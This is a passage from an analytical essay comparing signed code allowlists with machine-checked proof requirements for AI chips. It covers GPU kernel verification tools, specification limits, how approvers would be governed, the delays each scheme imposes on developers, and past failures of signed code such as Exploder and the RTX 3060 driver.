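Mai and colleagues used run-time checks even for some cases that a theorem prover could have settled, because the prover would have become part of the trusted computing base. Z3, a widely used prover, has about 525,000 lines of code and occasionally gives wrong answers. This is a good reason not to run a prover on the host and rely on its answers, but it is not an objection to proof-carrying code, where the producer runs the prover. An error in the prover then results in a bad proof, which the host's much smaller checker should reject.

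The Honeycomb prototype supported one AMD GPU, which also works without Honeycomb. Like Apple's scheme, Honeycomb therefore protects customers' data but does not stop the GPU's owner from running unchecked code.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Most work since Honeycomb has gone into finding proofs about GPU programs, and less into checking them at load time. *gpu_ext* (2025) is an exception. It lets people attach small BPF programs to GPU kernels, for example to guide how the driver manages memory. Linux's standard verifier checks each BPF program, and a further pass rejects any whose branches or loops depend on values that differ between threads running in step. *gpu_ext* then translates the program into PTX and inserts it into the GPU kernel. It checks only these added programs, not the rest of the GPU kernel. Sun's patches and the checker that Cai and colleagues built have brought supplied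 proofs back in Linux, but only for BPF programs on the CPU.

Systems that search for proofs now rely on language models. *ProofWright* (2025) reports proofs of memory safety and freedom from data races for 74% of a set of AI-written GPU kernels, taking about three minutes per kernel. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes their order. *KernelArmor*, which shares an author with Honeycomb, raised the figure to 89% on the same benchmark. On a much harder collection of 740 programs, it proved 11.4% safe and found potential bugs in 78.6%.

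In KernelArmor, a language model writes preconditions and loop invariants into the source code, and a verifier uses Z3 to check whether they suffice for a proof. A chip could not simply accept the result, because that would mean relying on both Z3 and the compiler that turns the source into machine code.

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) come closer to what Necula and Lee had in mind. Their system produces a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and anyone can recheck the certificate without running LARK. The certificate shows that a GPU kernel computes the same function as a reference program, assuming exact arithmetic. They took ten kernels from widely used AI software, made small changes so that LARK could read them, and obtained certificates for nine. The tenth had a data race, which was harmless because the program discarded the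 value it read, but LARK rejects all races.

LARK and Honeycomb check different properties, though. LARK's model of the GPU has unlimited memory, so it does not rule out writes beyond the end of a buffer. The fill program could receive a certificate even with 512 threads per block, since the buffer would still hold the right values. To prevent stray writes, a chip would need a specification that mentions them.

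### Tying the proof to the bytes, the launch and the chip

A proof is about a mathematical description of a program, so the host has to be sure that the description matches what will run. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) criticises ProofWright for using a language model in part of the translation from program to description when trying to prove that a program computes the right results. If the model makes a mistake, the proof may be valid but apply to a different program. LARK uses a fixed translator, then converts the translation back into program text and compares this with the original, byte for byte.

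LARK compares PTX or higher-level code, which a compiler must still turn into machine code. Necula and Lee avoided relying on the compiler by deriving their formula from the machine code, and Honeycomb's validator also checks machine code. As with signatures, the host must run the same copy that it checked, so Honeycomb keeps approved code in memory that GPU kernels cannot modify.

However, a proof about machine code applies to only one chip generation. *CuLifter* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's machine code, called SASS, changes between generations in instruction encoding, memory layout and thread synchronisation. As with signatures, developers would therefore need either a separate proof for each generation or one proof for the PTX together with a compiler that the chip could trust.

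A LARK certificate covers one launch with specific settings, so a different thread count needs another certificate. A proof can instead cover every launch that meets a stated condition. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* does this by defining a launch as a program, its thread arrangement and other settings, and the initial contents of memory.

With *g* blocks of *d* threads, the largest position in the fill program is *d*(*g* − 1) + (*d* − 1) = *gd* − 1, so the writes take up 4*gd* bytes. One proof then covers every launch for which 4*gd* ≤ 1,048,576, and the chip only has to check this inequality at each launch. A launch of 512 blocks of 512 threads passes, while 1,024 blocks of 512 threads fails. The chip should read *g* and *d* from the launch request itself, because if it used figures supplied with the proof, the user could declare one launch and run another.

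The proof also needs a model of the chip, because an instruction has no mathematical meaning until someone defines what it does. Necula and Lee used a simplified model of the Alpha processor that tests every address before using it and stops if the test fails. A valid proof shows that these tests always succeed, so the real processor, which has no such tests, will behave the same way. They could leave out caches and timing because neither changes the results of one program running alone.

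A model of a GPU must account for the order in which threads act. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a matrix multiplication that lacks a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. On a particular GPU the reads may always finish first, so the program passes every test, but the rules of PTX do not guarantee that order. A model based on how that GPU usually behaves would allow a proof that does not hold on other hardware.

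Where the rules in NVIDIA's documentation are ambiguous, the model in *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* allows more outcomes rather than fewer. If the model includes everything the chip can do, whatever holds for every outcome in the model also holds on the chip. Extra outcomes may prevent some correct programs from being proved correct, but a missing outcome could let a harmful program through.

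The model also has to handle arithmetic correctly. KernelArmor found an image-processing program that multiplies two 32-bit numbers to compute an address. With inputs of 65,536 and 32,768, the product is 2,147,483,648, one more than the largest signed 32-bit number. A check based on a model that used ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit, would miss this overflow.

The PTX model assumes that NVIDIA's compiler and chips follow the PTX rules, and that the program never does anything those rules leave undefined. Modelling the machine code, SASS, directly would remove the assumption about the compiler. But NVIDIA has not fully documented SASS, so a regulator that wanted proofs at that level would need the company's help or would have to work out the chip's behaviour by experiment.

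## Whom and what must each scheme trust?

Regulators need chips that refuse code only if they can't trust every chip owner to follow the rules. Both schemes remove the need to trust owners, but they require trust in other people, software and hardware instead.

| What could fail | Signed allowlist | Proof requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Reviewers must recognise a harmful program whenever one arrives | The specification's authors must describe the harm correctly in advance |
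| Honesty | Signers must not approve code they know to be harmful | Whoever approves the specification must not leave deliberate gaps |
| Compilation | Build tools must turn the reviewed source code into matching machine code | No compiler matters if the proof covers machine code; otherwise the compiler must be correct |
| Keys | Signers must keep their signing keys secret | Programs need no key, but the keys for changing the specification must stay secret |
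| Mathematics | Nobody must be able to forge a signature or find two files with the same hash | The logic must be free of contradictions and its assumptions must be true |
| Checking code | The signature check must be correct | The proof checker must be correct, and so must the procedure that works out what to prove |
| Knowledge of the chip | Reviewers must understand it well enough to spot danger | A formal model must include everything the chip can do |
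| Hardware | The chip must block rejected code even when its owner tampers with it | The same |

Reviewers for a signed allowlist judge programs one at a time, so a wrong approval usually lets in one program. Under machine-checked proofs, the people who write the specification make one judgement for all programs, so any gap they leave lets in every program that fits through it. They can also close the gap for every program at once.

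### Signed code that did harm

Signers can approve harmful code even if nobody has stolen a key. An early case involved ActiveX controls, small programs that Microsoft's Internet Explorer downloaded and ran as part of web pages. Under Authenticode, Microsoft's signing system, a company such as VeriSign checked a developer's identity and issued a certificate, which the developer could then use to sign any number of programs. The technology writer Simson Garfinkel reported at the time that the browser accepted and ran controls signed this way.

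In June 1996 Fred McLain, a programmer, posted an ActiveX control called Exploder on his website. It counted down ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and, on computers that allowed it, turned off the power. In August he signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, McLain said he could just as well have made the control reformat the user's hard disk. VeriSign revoked his certificate after several weeks of argument. This had little effect at first because Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check whether a certificate had been revoked.

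Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) defended Authenticode on the grounds that it identified the publisher, so users knew whom to hold accountable. The document acknowledged that Authenticode did not check programs for bugs or malice. O'Reilly points out that accountability could also fail, because a signed control, once running, might erase or edit the records that would identify it.

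VeriSign vouched for McLain without examining his code, so Exploder is weak evidence about an authority that reviews each program. But an authority that had to approve thousands of GPU kernels might well give established companies certificates and let them sign their own kernels. It would then have to trust those companies' judgement as well as its own.

It would also have to identify the companies correctly. In 2001 VeriSign issued two certificates to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft, though Microsoft (1996) had promised that certificates would end any worry about impostors. A VeriSign vice-president blamed an employee for not following the company's procedures, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Creates Patch for Digital Certificate Holes*. Software signed with these certificates would still have triggered a warning, but Microsoft's *Security Bulletin* cautioned that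 even a security-conscious user might click through it.

Careful signers can also approve a program with a flaw they have not noticed. On most personal computers, Secure Boot lets only signed programs run before the operating system starts. In 2020 researchers at the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in GRUB2, a boot program that most versions of Linux use. Signed copies of GRUB2 read their settings from an unsigned text file, and an overlong entry in that file could overflow a buffer and make the computer run an attacker's code without invalidating GRUB2's signature.

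An approved program can run unapproved code even if it has no flaw. An interpreter, such as Python, reads instructions from a file and carries them out. Its own bytes stay the same whatever file it reads, so an authority that signs it has in effect approved every program people write for it. A GPU kernel that read a list of operations from memory and performed them would raise the same problem. A proof requirement could handle this better for some rules. Someone might prove that the interpreter never writes outside its buffer whatever list it receives, but a rule about what the list computes would also require a proof about the list.

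The case closest to AI chips is NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card launched in February 2021 that deliberately slowed down when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to keep the cards available for gamers, and said that the driver, firmware and chip checked one another so that users could not remove the limit. In March it released a test driver for developers that accidentally included internal code, which lifted the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but people already had copies, which carried the company's signature. NVIDIA had written the rule, the driver and the check, and wanted the rule to hold. A second signer would have helped only by testing the driver for this mistake.

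### What the specification leaves out

A proof requirement would have blocked Exploder only if the specification had prohibited downloaded programs from shutting down the computer. That rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of it. Rules against harm from an AI model are often harder to write, because the harm depends on what people do with the model's output.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal and others like it because a proof applies to a mathematical description and never directly to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that internal bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to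 software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Dickson then argues that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a new virus was harmless, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Misinformation looks even harder to model, because a chatbot's developer can't know who will read an answer or where they will repeat it, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it's shown out of context. A chip's specification could control where in memory a model writes its answer, but nobody has a formula that separates misleading answers from honest ones.

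A commenter under Dickson's post thinks it is feasible to prove that a program behaves as its author intended. But to prove that it harms no other system, someone would have to describe every system it might reach, including bugs that nobody has found yet. For example, the program might send a database server on the internet a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger such a bug. This seems to me the strongest argument in the exchange, since it applies even when only software matters and there is no biology or psychology to describe.

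Omohundro replied and agreed with most of Dickson's specific points. His main answer is that engineers can design new systems that are easy to verify, so they do not need to verify existing ones. He compares this to building bridges, for which engineers already have precise safety rules. They could write those rules in Lean and require a proof that each design follows them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting the designer.

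Another commenter objected that a saboteur could follow every rule and still design a bridge that collapsed, because the rules assume the designer wants it to stand. Omohundro accepted that present engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He wants proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversary. This is a better standard, but someone still has to specify the class, and the proofs will not cover any attack that the specification omits.

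He agrees that nobody can yet determine automatically whether a DNA sequence is harmful. He therefore suggests that a synthesis machine might make only sequences that a governing body has signed as safe, with a proof that the machine cannot skip the signature check. For harmful DNA, his proof requirement becomes a signed allowlist with proven enforcement, and the governing body would have to be trustworthy for the same reasons as any other signer.

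Omohundro also says that he and Tegmark mainly want proofs for mundane purposes, such as software and hardware without exploitable holes. But in their paper they also said that anyone who wants to be sure an advanced AI never lies or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably obey those requirements. Dickson's argument succeeds against that claim, since nobody has shown how to state such requirements formally. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it, made a related complaint two months later in *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

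The argument is much weaker against narrower rules. A commenter who thought Dickson was uncharitable pointed to proposals for AI hardware that provably works only in certain places, for a limited time, or until someone switches it off remotely. A chip can measure time and receive signals without a model of human society, and memory safety is even easier to enforce. A proof requirement can enforce rules like these, but protection from the effects of a model's outputs in the world will require some other safeguard.

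### Does the chip match its model?

Even with a complete specification, a proof about a program can be trusted only as far as its model of the chip is accurate. Lee (2026), in *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation*, notes that earlier work on what GPU programs mean assumes an abstract machine that nobody has proved to match real hardware. The thesis, completed at MIT in August 2026, provides such a proof for one small GPU, Mangrove.

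Lee wrote rules for what each of Mangrove's instructions does and, separately, a circuit design in which instructions overlap and may finish out of order. A proof in Rocq, a proof tool similar to Lean, shows that the rules allow everything an outside observer could see the circuit do, assuming that programs have no data races. Programmers can then reason from the rules alone. Lee did so for a 22-instruction program that adds two lists of numbers, proving that it always finishes and leaves the right sums if the lists are in memory and the space for the results does not overlap them. The proof covers the circuit design as well as the program.

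The work also showed that the circuit can reorder a program's accesses to memory and to certain control registers in a way that the simplest model forbids. Lee therefore added a rule that programs must not write to those registers while more than one group of threads is active. Someone who had only assumed that the hardware followed the simplest model could have proved things about a program that were false on the real circuit.

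Mangrove is much simpler than a commercial AI chip. It has a single core and no data cache, while an NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 192 units broadly comparable to that core, by Petrie and Aarne's count. When multiplying matrices in its smaller configuration, Mangrove took more than twice as many clock cycles as Vortex, an unverified open-source GPU, and its clock ran at about half the speed. Lee attributes the extra cycles to the missing cache, which designers could add without redoing the proof about the core.

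Lee's proof also assumes that the arithmetic circuits work correctly, so it would not reveal a faulty multiplier. Engineers can verify such circuits separately. A hardware engineer who commented on Dickson's post cites a 2023 paper in which proving one type of division correct took 7.5 hours of computing. But the engineer adds that designers can formally verify only small parts of a chip.

A subtler gap is that Lee proved one version of the design and ran another. Lee wrote the design in one hardware language and translated it by hand into another for the proof. An unverified compiler turned the original into the version that ran on a physical chip. A mistake in either step could make the working GPU differ from the proven one.

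Lee's thesis is also evidence on another disagreement between Dickson and Omohundro. In 2024 Omohundro repeated a forecast that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD. If anything, that forecast was cautious. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but much less with models and specifications. Lee used AI extensively to write the proofs but wrote the specifications by hand, with corrections where AI found errors. That fits Dickson's view, though one thesis can't settle the matter.

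People who rely on the proof must also trust the logic it uses. If that logic contained a contradiction, standard rules of reasoning would allow a proof of anything, including a false claim that a program stays inside its buffer. For the main hardware proof, Lee added only one assumption to Rocq's logic, the widely used one that two functions are the same if they always give the same output for the same input. Proofs in other fields rest on riskier assumptions. Omohundro notes that cryptographers assume without proof that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If that assumption is false, the proofs that depend on it guarantee nothing. Bugs in the proof checker could be just as damaging.

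Physical effects in the hardware are a further danger. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until the electrical disturbance flips bits in nearby cells. A program with a valid proof that it never writes outside its buffer could therefore still change data outside it. Omohundro, who raises this example himself, would model the electrical effect and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. This could work for Rowhammer because engineers already know about it, but they cannot model effects that nobody has discovered. Signed code can also cause Rowhammer bit flips if reviewers miss the dangerous pattern.

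Both schemes also require trust in the individual chip in the data centre. Dickson asks how anyone could know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back doors. An inspector might have to take the machine apart to check. A signed allowlist has the same problem, because a back door in the signature-checking circuit would let an attacker run any code.

The chip's owner could also tamper with it, so Petrie and Aarne would put the chip and its checking hardware in a protective enclosure. A seal that reveals tampering may be enough to prove how someone used a chip in the past. But a chip that must keep refusing code that fails the check needs an enclosure that permanently disables it before an attacker can get around the check.

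Rival countries may not trust each other's hardware at all. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests that two blocs could each build a security processor to the same design requirements. A device containing both processors would lock if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would achieve nothing without a matching one in the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device unless they thought the two were colluding. The blocs would still need to agree on the part that compares the outputs, perhaps by enclosing it in several protective layers made by different blocs.

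### Who sets the specification?

Under a proof requirement, somebody still has to write the specification, decide when to change it and mark which version is genuine, most obviously by signing it. The scheme therefore still needs an authority with signing keys, although that authority approves rules instead of programs.

Petrie and Aarne's proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, has the most detailed plan for such an authority. An agreed group could update the rules that the added processor enforces, and those rules could include a specification for permitted code. The plan starts from threshold approval, with stricter thresholds for bigger changes.

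Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work between states. The manufacturer would build in the public keys of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and the chip would accept new rules only if every approver signed them. If fewer signatures were enough, the others could outvote a state and pass rules that slowed down the chips or models it relied on. But requiring unanimity lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

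Suppose three approvers must all sign each new specification. Each version expires after, say, three months, and chips that have not received a newer one lock themselves. This forces owners to update, as Petrie and Aarne's expiring licences would. But if the approvers could not agree on a replacement, every chip would lock, and any one approver could extract concessions by threatening to withhold its signature. Petrie and Aarne would therefore let fewer approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the current version's expiry date.

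Extensions create a loophole if they need only one signature. After A, B and C all sign a stricter specification in response to a new danger, A could secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. If an extension needed two signatures, A would have to find an accomplice, but A and B could then threaten to withhold extensions until C met their demands.

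Aarne and Petrie consider two other remedies. Chips could report which version they were running, but an owner might hide some chips and claim they had been lost in transit. Or each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and will not produce two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this device to further research.

The approvers could also give up some of their power by building in fallback rules that nobody can revoke. A chip whose specification had expired would return to these rules instead of locking. They might permit any computation on a small cluster with slow connections, or the use of models the approvers had once confirmed to be safe. This would limit abuse of the power to set rules, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it is hard to choose how permissive the fallback should be. Generous rules would leave the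 approvers with little to control, and very strict ones would be almost the same as having no fallback.

Fallback rules that nobody can revoke are also hard to repair. If they contained a security flaw, the approvers could not fix it without chip owners' cooperation. Under a proof requirement, the flaw might be a condition missing from the fallback specification. A program that exploited the omission would still have a valid proof, so chips would keep accepting it.

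Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. They expect rules about future rules to be difficult to implement in general, but a chip with a proof checker might be able to enforce this one. The approvers would supply a proof that the new specification allows every program the old one allowed, and the chip would check the proof before accepting the change. The ratchet would protect developers from new restrictions, but it would also prevent the approvers from closing any gap they later found in the specification, since that would mean forbidding something the old version allowed.

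## How much legitimate work does each scheme turn away or delay?

Suppose a researcher changes one line of a GPU kernel to make it faster. The compiled bytes change, so a signed allowlist requires a new signature, whereas a proof requirement lets the researcher run the kernel without anyone's permission once there is a new proof.

Some edits don't require a new signature or proof. For example, the learning rate, which sets how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of training data, is usually a number that the program receives at launch. Changing it doesn't change the program's bytes, so the old signature remains valid, and so does the old proof if it covers every learning rate. But an authority that signed whole jobs would have to approve each new value. Edits that produce new machine code do require a new signature or proof. They are common in AI research because people tune GPU kernels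 by hand and frameworks such as PyTorch generate new kernels automatically.

### A day of small changes

Imagine a researcher who makes 30 changes to a GPU kernel in a day. Each takes 15 minutes to write and test, and the researcher needs the result of one before deciding on the next. If a scheme delays each change by *d* minutes, the work takes 30 × (15 + *d*) minutes.

| What follows each change | Wait | Time for 30 changes |
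|---|---|---|
| No check | None | 7.5 hours |
| A service signs automatically, without reading the code | 1 minute | 8 hours |
| A person reviews and signs within the hour | 1 hour | 37.5 hours |
| A person reviews and signs the next day | 24 hours | About 30 days |
| A fixed procedure finds the proof | Under 1 second | 7.5 hours |
| An AI system repairs the old proof quickly | 10 minutes | 12.5 hours |
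| An AI system repairs the old proof slowly | 2 hours | 67.5 hours |

These waits are assumptions, except for the sub-second wait, which resembles Honeycomb's checking times, and the two-hour repair, which comes from Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*. In that paper, AI agents wrote proofs about smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. One proof took 18 hours to write and just under two hours to repair after the source code changed. These proofs show that a contract does everything its specification says. A proof that code stays inside a buffer shows much less, so it may be quicker to repair. But smart contracts are at most 24 kilobytes long and have no parallel threads, so proofs about AI chip code could also take longer to repair.

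The waits matter less if the changes do not depend on one another. A researcher who wants to compare 30 versions could submit them all at once and lose one day to human review instead of 30. Proof repairs can also run in parallel, if somebody pays for the computing.

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and their hardware not to interfere with development and debugging. Their rough guess is that a burden would be significant if it raised costs by 1–2% in typical circumstances, or by 5% where regulation demanded it. Researchers' time is only part of the cost, but even the one-minute wait makes this researcher's day 7% longer.

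A small change to a program can break its proof even when the program's behaviour stays the same. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) made 458 edits to short Lean programs that provably left their behaviour the same, then checked whether existing proofs still worked without alteration. After structural edits, such as moving part of a program into a separate function, only 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked. For three AI systems that specialise in proofs, the figure was between 13% and 27%.

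Most of the breaks were minor, though. Changing a single name repaired 51 of the 54 broken human-written proofs suited to this kind of repair, and 58 of 85 AI-written ones. A tool could try such repairs in seconds. But a researcher's edits often change what a program does, and then the proof may need a new argument.

A chip that requires proofs also forces developers to have a proof for a program before they can test it on that chip. *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks* (2026), which is about AI agents that design data systems, warns against starting a proof immediately, because the effort is wasted if the program turns out to be faulty. In its preliminary experiments, the AI that wrote proofs used substantially more tokens (the units of text that language models process) than the AI that wrote code, so testing first saves tokens.

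One remedy is to leave some development machines unrestricted, which would help under a signed allowlist too. Apple, for example, lets developers try unreviewed apps on their own registered devices. For AI chips, the unrestricted machines would have to be too few or too weak for the work the rule is meant to prevent. They would suit someone fixing a GPU kernel, but not someone who needs thousands of accelerators to test whether a new training method works at scale.

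### Waiting for a signature

App stores have the most experience reviewing software in bulk. Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours on average. In 2024 it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions and rejected about 1.9 million, or about one in four. Google warns Android developers that some reviews take up to seven days, and longer in exceptional cases.

The rejection rate is a poor guide to how much legitimate work an authority for AI chips would turn away, because some of the rejected apps crashed, invaded users' privacy or were fraudulent, and developers can correct an app and submit it again. The volume of submissions is more informative. Apple's 7.7 million come to about 21,000 a day, as many as 700 researchers would produce if each made 30 changes a day. A single large AI company could therefore give an authority as many submissions to review as all iPhone developers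 together give Apple. Signing automatically would be fast, but the signature would then show only who submitted the code.

Delays can be much longer when the signer has little reason to help. Nouveau is an open-source Linux driver for NVIDIA's graphics cards. Its developers worked out much of the cards' behaviour by experiment, and they could write their own firmware for older cards. In September 2014 NVIDIA launched the first GeForce GTX 900 series cards, on which important control processors gave full privileges only to firmware that NVIDIA had signed.

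NVIDIA released signed firmware for 3D graphics on these cards in early 2016, over a year after the launch. It did not release the firmware that Nouveau needed to raise the cards' clock speeds, so under Nouveau the cards stayed close to their low startup speeds. Owners who wanted full performance had to use NVIDIA's driver.

The problem eased for newer cards because NVIDIA changed their design. Since the Turing generation of 2018, its GPUs have had a larger control processor whose firmware can manage clock speeds itself. In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code of part of its driver, which showed how to work with that firmware, and in January 2024 Linux 6.7 let Nouveau use the firmware. These changes did not help the GTX 900 cards, which lack this processor.

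NVIDIA offered outsiders no regular way to get firmware signed, and that was enough to hold up Nouveau without anyone finding fault with its code. A regulator could do better by promising a decision within a fixed time and hearing appeals. A proof requirement would have let Nouveau's developers proceed without NVIDIA's approval, for example by proving that their firmware never exceeded a safe voltage. But they would have needed an accurate model of the hardware, and NVIDIA had not published enough documentation to build one.

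### Safe programs that an automatic checker refuses

Linux's verifier for BPF programs also turns away legitimate work, even when nobody withholds approval. *Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 code changes in the histories of popular BPF projects that developers made to get a safe program past the verifier. The researchers confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

The most common workaround, used in 27 cases, was to simplify or split up a program that exceeded the verifier's complexity limits. In 22 cases, developers rewrote their source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze. In 15, they restructured a program so that the verifier could track the program's values, and in nine they worked around bugs in the verifier. One project's developers had to write their own versions of the standard functions for filling and copying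 memory.

BMC, a system that speeds up a popular data cache, needed only two BPF programs in principle, but its developers had to split them into seven and limit the amount of data it could handle. Cilium, a networking project, uses a field that Linux labels as a 32-bit number but that stands for a memory address. The compiler copied the field as a number, and the verifier then rejected the program's use of it as an address. The developers avoided the problem by writing that step in assembly language.

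The survey does not show how often the verifier refuses safe programs, because it counts only workarounds that developers recorded and misses programs that people gave up on. Developers cannot easily predict a refusal. Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, quote Linux's documentation as saying that the only way to find out whether the verifier will accept a program is to try to load it.

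Solleza and colleagues propose that developers write in small specialised languages. Each language's compiler would build programs from pieces that the compiler's makers had already tested against the verifier, and would move everything else into an ordinary application outside the operating-system kernel. Using pre-tested pieces suits AI chips well, since a library of operators with ready-made proofs would cover much everyday work. The fallback does not suit them, because moving heavy arithmetic from an accelerator to a CPU would usually make it far too slow.

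Jia and colleagues propose dropping the verifier. Developers would write in a restricted form of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out most memory errors, and run-time checks would handle the rest. This avoids the refusals but adds the Rust compiler to the trusted computing base. An AI chip that receives only machine code could not easily identify the compiler that produced it, so the chip would probably need a signature from the compiler's operator.

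Supplied proofs are a less drastic answer. In tests of the method behind Sun's patches, they allowed the verifier to accept 403 of 512 BPF programs it had refused. Cai and colleagues also conclude that supplied proofs can let Linux accept more programs. GPU checkers such as LARK and Honeycomb refuse some harmless code too.

### The labour of proof

Until recently, writing proofs took too much work for a proof requirement to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. At that ratio, a team that spent a month on a program would need ten months to prove it correct.

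AI has greatly reduced the effort this takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and its partner Theorem began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into mathematical claims that the compiled program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for every input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, and the proof tool Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

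Claude also found hundreds of bugs and patched the libraries before proving the corrected versions. A chip that required proofs would have correctly rejected the originals. Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets Claude could not prove.

These proofs do not show that the libraries are free of bugs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a made-up library that reads a stream of data piece by piece. The library mistakenly limits each read to the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains. The fuzz test reads only once, from the beginning, so it never reads past the end, and a proof can establish this for every input. But if another program makes two 40-byte reads in a row from a 64-byte stream, the second read starts at byte 40 and continues to byte 80, 16 bytes past the end.

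Lim and colleagues want proofs that cover every permitted sequence of calls to a library. To that end, they have published test programs for 29 libraries and invited others to prove them. The sequences can be arbitrarily long, which makes the proofs harder. The lack of such proofs matters less for a chip that receives a complete program, since the proof needs to cover only the calls that program makes. It would matter a great deal for a library of operators that developers could combine freely.

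*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, late 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the unmodified machine code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, which people don't need to review. The result still relies on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to review and trust, or roughly one line for every 250 lines of proof.

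Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou report detailed figures for nine of the 35 smart contracts that their agents proved. These nine proofs took six to 35 hours each, and four needed no human help after the first instruction. Writing each specification took another one to five hours.

Proofs take more work on more complicated hardware. Anthropic's proofs are for RISC-V, a fairly simple processor design, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program, six weeks after the project began. Even the routine for comparing two pieces of text had 316 instructions in the x86 system software, compared with 14 in the RISC-V version. The x86 proof assumes one specific CPU model.

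Writing proofs still takes most of the effort in verifying code. When AI agents verified C libraries in *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026), it used more than 82% of the machine time and 88% of the tokens. For one cryptographic function, the final check ran past its time limit even after the agents had completed every step of the proof. A chip would also have a time limit, so developers would need proofs that are quick to check as well as valid.

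A verified compiler could save developers from repeating part of the proof work for every program. Once someone proves that the compiler always preserves a program's behaviour, a proof about the source code carries over to the machine code every time a developer recompiles it. CompCert is such a compiler for the C language, with proofs in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how AI agents moved its core to Lean in six weeks, using 83.5 billion tokens, mostly to reread the same material. That is expensive for one developer, but a chip maker could afford it and offer the compiler to all its customers.

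None of these projects proved anything about a GPU program with thousands of threads. The closest evidence is KernelArmor's 89% success rate on AI-written GPU kernels. Some of the other 11% may have been unsafe, but a chip that required proofs would have rejected all of them.

### Code that a reviewer can approve without a proof

A human reviewer can accept evidence that falls short of a proof. Suppose a GPU kernel repeats a calculation until the answer stops changing, and in years of use it has always finished within 50 rounds. If the specification requires every program to finish, the developer has to prove that the answer will stop changing for every possible input, and perhaps nobody can. A reviewer might reasonably approve the program based on its record.

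The developer can often get a program through the chip's proof check by changing it slightly. Limiting a loop to 1,000 rounds makes it easy to prove that the calculation finishes, and would never affect normal use. Run-time checks on memory addresses also make a proof easier. Mathematicians have shown that any reliable system of proof must leave some safe programs unproved, but for simple rules about memory and stopping, a little rewriting solves the problem in most practical cases. The reviewer has a greater advantage when the rule concerns a program's purpose or consequences, which nobody knows how to formalise.

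Reviewers can also make exceptions in an emergency. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in a GPU kernel that many data centres use, and its developers wrote a fix within an hour, an approving authority with staff on call could sign the fix in minutes, although reviewers in a hurry are more likely to miss a mistake. A new proof might take two hours, or 18 if the fix changed the program too much for the old proof to help. Until the proof was ready, operators would have to keep running the flawed version or stop the service. The chip could accept an emergency signature in place of a proof, but whoever controlled that signature could then run code without one.

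## How easily could each scheme be used for censorship?

Censorship here means refusing code because of who wrote it, who uses it or what it expresses, rather than because it breaks a published safety rule. A chip can reject a GPU kernel for writing outside its buffer without censoring anyone, but an approving authority is censoring if it withholds its signature from a harmless kernel because the author has criticised the government.

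### The dispute over trusted computing

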